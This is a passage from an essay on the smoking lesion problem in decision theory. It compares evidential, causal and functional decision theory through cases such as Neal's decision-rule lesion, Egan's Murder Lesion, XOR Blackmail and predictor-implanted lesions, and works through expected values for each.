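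Ahmed also suggests that Susan could gain the missing knowledge by deliberating. As she becomes confident that she will smoke, she can infer that she has the desire. Schwarz thinks this inference comes either too early or too late. While she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be further bad news. Once she is certain, she has already decided, and V(refrain) is undefined because she gives refraining zero credence.

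This exchange assumes that Susan can have credences about an act she is still considering. Isaac Levi denied this, with the slogan "Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction". Liu and Price defend the slogan, while Ahmed and, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek reject it. Other philosophers have used models of how an agent's credences change as she deliberates to argue against the tickle defence. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that, on an adequate account of deliberation, an agent can break the correlation by examining her own beliefs and desires, though he calls his proposal modest.

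Ahmed has another argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose Susan knows that smoking would be worse news than refraining, and that if she refrains it will be for that reason. By refraining she would then learn only that she acts on such considerations, and perhaps that she tends to follow EDT, neither of which is evidence about whether she has the lesion. So smoking would not be worse news, which contradicts the initial supposition.

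Schwarz answers with a case he calls Smoking Lesion 2. Its gene gives people such a strong desire to smoke that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, and all of them smoke. The agent does not have the gene, but she does not know this or how strong her desire is. Ahmed's argument fails here because she cannot tell whether smoking is bad news given her own desires. But refraining would show that she does not have the gene. If half the population has it and 20% of the others smoke, V(refrain) is 990,000 and V(smoke) is about 174,000, so EDT favours refraining. Schwarz is not completely sure that the case is coherent, but if it is, he thinks EDT is in trouble even if nobody could be in this position.

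### A lesion that affects the decision rule

Ahmed's argument also assumes that a tendency to follow EDT is not itself evidence about the lesion. He defends this by considering people who have never heard of the lesion. In any realistic case, they too smoke more if they have it. But EDT and CDT give them the same advice, since they do not know that smoking is a sign of anything. The lesion must therefore make them smoke in some way other than by changing which theory they follow.

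In August 2026, Neal accepted this reasoning for the case Ahmed had in mind, and described a different one. In Neal's case, everyone once wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Everyone also mistakenly believed that smoking and cancer were correlated without either causing the other. Some people smoked and some did not. Later research found that a real correlation had appeared. A randomised trial of smoking found no difference in cancer rates, and interviews found no difference between smokers and non-smokers in what they believed or wanted. The remaining explanation is a lesion that affects which decision rule people use. People with the lesion tend to reason in a way that favours smoking, as CDT does, and also tend to get cancer.

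Sjölander makes a related point with a formal model. If every agent follows EDT or CDT, then an agent's decision theory and picture of the world determine whether she smokes. A lesion that affects neither cannot affect her smoking. To get the correlation between the lesion and smoking, one must either include people who follow some other rule or have the lesion influence agents' theories or their pictures of the world. In Neal's story, the lesion influences which theory they follow.

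The smoker has no informative tickle in this case, because everyone wants to smoke. If smoking and the lesion are as strongly correlated as before, a final decision to smoke raises her probability of having the lesion to 0.8, and a decision to refrain lowers it to 0.2. The naive news values are then 207,000 for smoking and 794,000 for refraining again, so EDT seems to favour refraining.

Neal would still smoke. He imagines noticing that people he thinks choose rationally get cancer more often than people who choose badly. It would be odd to try to avoid cancer by doing something one thinks irrational, and he doubts that this is coherent. A smoker who falls ill can say that she had the lesion through no fault of her own, just as she could when it affected her desires. Neal asks evidentialists why they would smoke in that case and not in this one.

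Eells had ruled out such cases by assuming that the agents are rational, and so all use the correct rule. Neal replies that this requires everyone to have settled which rule is correct, when the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people can be wrong about this for decades. Ahmed cannot easily call the case impossible either. As Neal notes, Ahmed has argued, in writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, that a common cause can undermine the tickle defence by affecting how people deliberate. In that dilemma, two people each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

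An evidentialist could extend the tickle defence to the decision rule. Suppose the smoker knows before she decides that she follows EDT. In Neal's population, this knowledge is evidence that lowers her probability of having the lesion to about 0.2, whether or not she smokes. V(smoke) is then 795,000 and V(refrain) is 794,000, so EDT recommends smoking. But the same reasoning applies to everyone else who knows that they follow EDT. If they all smoke, the rule no longer separates smokers from non-smokers, and the correlation disappears. For the correlation to last, some people must not know which rule they follow, or must apply it badly, and Lewis said a decision theory should also guide such partly rational agents.

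The other answer is to accept that she should refrain. Someone who would take one box in Newcomb's problem may find this tolerable, since the case now resembles Newcomb's problem more closely than the original smoking lesion did. But refraining does worse under Sjölander's way of comparing theories, which asks how well people would do on average if a policy-maker could make everyone follow a given theory, for example through education. Education would not change who has the lesion, so the number of cancers would be the same either way, but the average result would be 501,000 if everyone learned to smoke and 500,000 if everyone learned to refrain.

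## The case as a test of later theories, 2007 to 2026

In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005, published in 2007), Egan agreed that the smoker should smoke but used another lesion case to argue that CDT, like EDT, is wrong. He counted himself among the many philosophers who had converted to CDT because EDT recommends managing the news.

### Egan's Murder Lesion

In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), Soares and Levinstein work through a version of the problem by the causal decision theorist James Joyce. A citizen has a gun aimed at Alfred, a despot. Killing him would make life in the country better, but a miss would enrage him and make life much worse. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot and also makes their hands shake. Of the people who have the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the people who don't, 10% shoot, and they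 always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0.

If the citizen knows only these statistics, her credence that she has the lesion is 0.2:

- U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2
- U(hold fire) = 0

So U favours shooting. But among 1,000 such people, 160 with the lesion and 80 without it shoot, so two in three shooters miss. V(shoot) is therefore about −16.7, and EDT favours holding fire. Egan thought holding fire was clearly right.

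In Lewis's theory, the probability that the smoker has the lesion doesn't affect her choice, because smoking is better by 1,000 either way. It does matter in the citizen's case, because her lesion changes what shooting would cause. A forum post, *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, changes the smoker's case in the same way, with a gene that both causes people to smoke and makes smoking dangerous for them. CDT and EDT disagree in this case only if the gene is rare. Suppose one person in 2,000 has it, and smoking raises a carrier's risk of cancer from 0.01 to 0.99. With the usual payoffs, U is 990,510 for smoking and 990,000 for refraining, so CDT favours smoking. If 80% of carriers and 20% of other people smoke, V(smoke) is only about 989,000, so EDT favours refraining.

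Joyce replies that the citizen has stopped calculating too early. When she sees that shooting has the higher U, she should become more confident that she will shoot, and that is evidence that she has the lesion. U(shoot) is 10 − 40 × C(lesion), so it falls to zero when C(lesion) reaches 0.25. On the figures above, this happens when she is about 32% confident that she will shoot. The two acts then have the same U, and on Joyce's view she may do either.

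Soares and Levinstein think this is still too favourable to shooting. They imagine causalists who decide by tossing a mental coin weighted to match their credences, in a case where shooting and the lesion are almost perfectly correlated. These causalists would shoot a quarter of the time, nearly always miss, and average −7.5, while people who never shoot get 0. Armendt (2019), however, argues in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that Murder Lesion and similar problems are not counterexamples to CDT. Ahmed (2010), though an evidentialist, argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases do not refute CDT if Newcomb's problem has not already done so.

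### One box and a cigarette

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a theory on which a rational agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent could not consistently do both, because the two problems have the same structure.

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats the problems differently because of what a predictor does. An agent's decision function is the set of rules that selects an act based on her beliefs and goals. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 because they compute the same function, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the calculators' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, since painting one green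 would not change the other's colour.

A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. If the agent's decision function gave a different output, so would the model, and the prediction would change. The lesion contains no such model, and a different decision would not change it.

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill has a convenient notation for this. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, writes P(S † A) for the probability that S would be true if the agent's algorithm had output A. According to FDT, the value of an act is

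Σ P(S † A) × value of doing A when S is true

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.99 on the supposition that her function outputs "one box", and 0.01 on the supposition that it outputs "both". Taking one box is therefore worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 11,000, the same values as V gives. In the smoking lesion, her probability of having the lesion is the same on either supposition. If that probability is 0.5, smoking is worth 501,000 and refraining is worth 500,000, the same values as U gives.

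Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who faces first one problem and then the other, and compare average payoffs:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive EDT | One box: 990,000 | Refrain: 500,000 | 1,490,000 |
| CDT | Both boxes: 11,000 | Smoke: 501,000 | 512,000 |
| FDT | One box: 990,000 | Smoke: 501,000 | 1,491,000 |

The table assumes that the evidentialist uses naive EDT and that half the followers of each theory have the lesion. The ranking can change if the second assumption is dropped. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that if she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she follows EDT. His hope would be sensible if the lesion affected which theory people follow, as in Neal's decision-rule lesion. If 20% of EDT's followers and 80% of FDT's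 had the lesion, the refrainers would average 794,000 and the smokers 207,000, though no individual would have gained by refraining.

### Would she tie her own hands?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ even by CDT's standards. Suppose that before the predictor examines a CDT agent, someone offers her a contract that binds her to take one box. Signing would cause the predictor to expect one box, and would raise her expected payoff from 11,000 to 990,000, so she should pay up to 979,000 for the contract. A contract never to smoke would deprive her of pleasure worth 1,000 and leave her chance of cancer unchanged, so she should refuse it even if it were free.

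This shows a real difference between a lesion and a predictor, but a causalist can explain it without giving up CDT, because signing early influences the prediction and choosing late does not. The contract supports one-boxing only if an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this condition, and they think a theory is seriously flawed if it advises its followers to stop using it. They report that some causalists, including Joyce, say it is rational to want to be bound and also rational, if unbound, to take both boxes.

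### What is left of the case against EDT

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the tickle defence yields a version of EDT that smokes, though it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Later they call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused". Their formal model assumes that people with the lesion enjoy smoking, that people without it slightly dislike it, and that the agent cannot tell which group she is in. In this model FDT gains only 500 by smoking at even odds, because the function with a preference for smoking controls her act only if she has the lesion. They agree with Eells that such ignorance of one's own desires is contrived, note that the correlation would disappear if everyone followed EDT, and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

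They replace it with XOR Blackmail, a case by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to her asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. If she pays, she can be sure she has no termites, so V(pay) is −1,000. If she refuses, she can be sure she has them, so V(refuse) is −1,000,000. Under EDT she should pay, however well she knows her own desires.

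Yet paying does not affect whether a house has termites. Suppose one house in ten has them and the predictor never errs. People who would pay get the letter whenever their house has no termites, so they lose an average of $900 each and are as likely to have termites as everyone else. Under both CDT and FDT, refusing is the rational choice.

It is harder to defend EDT against this case than against the smoking lesion, but the right choice in it is less obvious. Soares and Levinstein, who also prefer this case, expect some readers to be tempted to pay, whereas hardly anyone is tempted to tell the smoker to refrain.

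### How much like a lesion can a predictor be?

FDT must distinguish predictors from lesions, and MacAskill doubts that there is a good way to do so. A predictor does not have to model anyone's decision function. It might use only nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. If 60% of Scots and 40% of the English take one box, and equal numbers of each play, this predictor is right 60% of the time. V is then 600,000 for one box and 401,000 for both. But nationality appears to be merely a statistical sign, as the lesion is, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes.

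MacAskill thinks that most possible predictors are of this kind, so FDT would usually recommend taking both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one was supposed to motivate the theory. Abram Demski, a defender of related theories, suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this result. I think they can do so consistently, but MacAskill is right that they would lose some of the theory's original appeal, because people who favour one box seldom ask how the predictor works.

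A second objection is that a seemingly irrelevant change to a case can change FDT's recommendation. Suppose a lesion-like condition tends to make people take one box and also, by some physical route, tends to put money in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that a person inspects the condition and puts the money in. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to switch to one box, and asks why a person's involvement in the causal route should matter. They could answer that it matters only if that person models the agent's decision. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that a poor model weakens the dependence on the decision without removing it. If the chance of a full box is higher by d on the supposition that the agent's decision function outputs "one box", FDT recommends one box when d exceeds 0.001. The recommendation can then change without a sudden jump in d, but FDT's supporters still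 need to explain how to measure d.

MacAskill doubts that they can give one, because he thinks there is no fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. For example, a foreign calculator might put a minus sign before every answer where ours has none, and whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what the minus sign means there. Demski replied that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term, and that other decision theories face these problems too.

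Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, raised a related worry in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). A function's output is a matter of logic, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "both" implies that the opaque box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. Without one, the claim that a different output would change the prediction but not the lesion rests on intuition.

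Schwarz also denies that average payoffs settle the matter. Someone who already faces a full box gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so CDT does better when the comparison is between people in the same situation. He grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. A forum post of July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, describes the debate as deadlocked.

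### Neal's predictor

MacAskill's example of the Scots leaves out the condition that they do not know the predictor goes by nationality. A Scot who knows this can work out what is in the box before she chooses, so she learns nothing more from her choice. Neal describes a predictor that avoids this difficulty by sorting people into categories they cannot identify, such as those based on brain volume or gene variants.

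In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is right about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. V is 770,000 for taking one box and 231,000 for taking both. The method doesn't require simulating anyone's thoughts or any new technology. It does require some deception, because the predictor has to learn how people choose when they believe it is already accurate.

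Neal uses an intermediate case to argue that anyone who would smoke should take both boxes here. A predictor makes one forecast for all adults in Toronto, based on what most of them would do. Participants know that either 80% or 20% of Torontonians take one box, but not which. A typical Torontonian who takes one box should therefore be 80% confident that the box is full. But if it is full for her, it is full for everyone, and her neighbours who take both boxes get $1,000 more than she does.

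In this case, as in the smoking lesion, the choice is evidence only because the agent does not know which common causes are at work. They might be genes, schooling or a book that many people in the city have read. Neal thinks that if the agent knew exactly how these causes had shaped her choice and the forecast, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the causes are, she should also take both when she does not know them. The same reasoning applies to the predictor that uses categories. Neal suspects that people resist this reasoning because a lesion is easy to picture as either present or absent, while a real predictor's success would have countless interacting causes.

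Ahmed rejects the inference from what the agent should do if she knew the causes to what she should do when she doesn't. Her act is a symptom of what is in the box before she learns the causes but not afterwards, so he thinks she faces two different problems. Neal replies by imagining a test for the decision-rule lesion. He thinks EDT would recommend that the smoker pay a small fee for it and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. Whether EDT recommends this depends on what choosing the test indicates about whether she has the lesion. If choosing the test is as good a sign as refraining, testing and then smoking is worth 795,000 minus the fee, against 794,000 for refraining untested. If choosing the test leaves her at even odds of having the lesion, testing and then smoking is worth only 501,000 before the fee, and EDT would advise against even a free test.

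On its most natural reading, FDT gives the same recommendation as Neal for this predictor. It also does so for a predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts, but for different reasons. Neal argues that, on a functionalist view of the mind, such a simulation would be conscious, so a participant could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be filled or left empty, and CDT itself recommends taking only one box.

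### A lesion put there by a predictor

The two kinds of case can be combined. Suppose a predictor models a woman's decision function, forecasts whether she will smoke, and implants the cancer-causing lesion only if it expects her to. The lesion has no effect on her choice. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, her chance of cancer is 0.9802 supposing her function outputs "smoke" and 0.0198 supposing it outputs "refrain". FDT values smoking at 20,800 and refraining at 980,200, so it recommends refraining. CDT still recommends smoking, because her choice can't change whether she has the lesion. Before the predictor examines her, though, a CDT agent would give up as much as 959,400 in value to be bound to refrain.

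A doctor could not tell this lesion from the ordinary kind. Both are the same tissue and carry the same risk, and smoking makes neither worse. But according to FDT, whether the agent should smoke depends on how the lesion got there. Someone who finds one-boxing natural may accept this, but Lewis's ostrich charge against EDT seems to apply to FDT as well.

If the implanted lesion also made her smoke, a defender of FDT would need to explain how. A function always gives the same output for the same input, so no lesion can change what FDT recommends to someone with given beliefs and desires. Soares and Levinstein addressed this difficulty in the Murder Lesion problem by saying that the lesion must affect whether the agent follows the recommendation. In their model, everyone is born with one of two programs. One sometimes shoots automatically, the other sometimes holds fire automatically, and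 both otherwise do what FDT recommends. People with the lesion are more likely to have the program that sometimes shoots.

Suppose both programs act automatically 90% of the time. FDT then controls the remaining 10% of choices, and people whose choices it controls are no more likely than anyone else to have the lesion. For them, shooting has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends shooting. Egan objected to CDT for giving the same verdict. Soares and Levinstein defend the verdict by saying that shooters do worse on average only because of factors outside FDT's control. Two-boxers give much the same explanation for their empty boxes.

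The verdict also depends on the assumption that FDT controls people's choices equally often whether or not they have the lesion. If it controlled half the choices of people with the lesion and a tenth of everyone else's, a policy of shooting would change the average payoff by 0.2 × 0.5 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −2.2, and FDT would recommend not shooting. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that the correct answer can depend on how the details are filled in, and Egan's story leaves those details unspecified.
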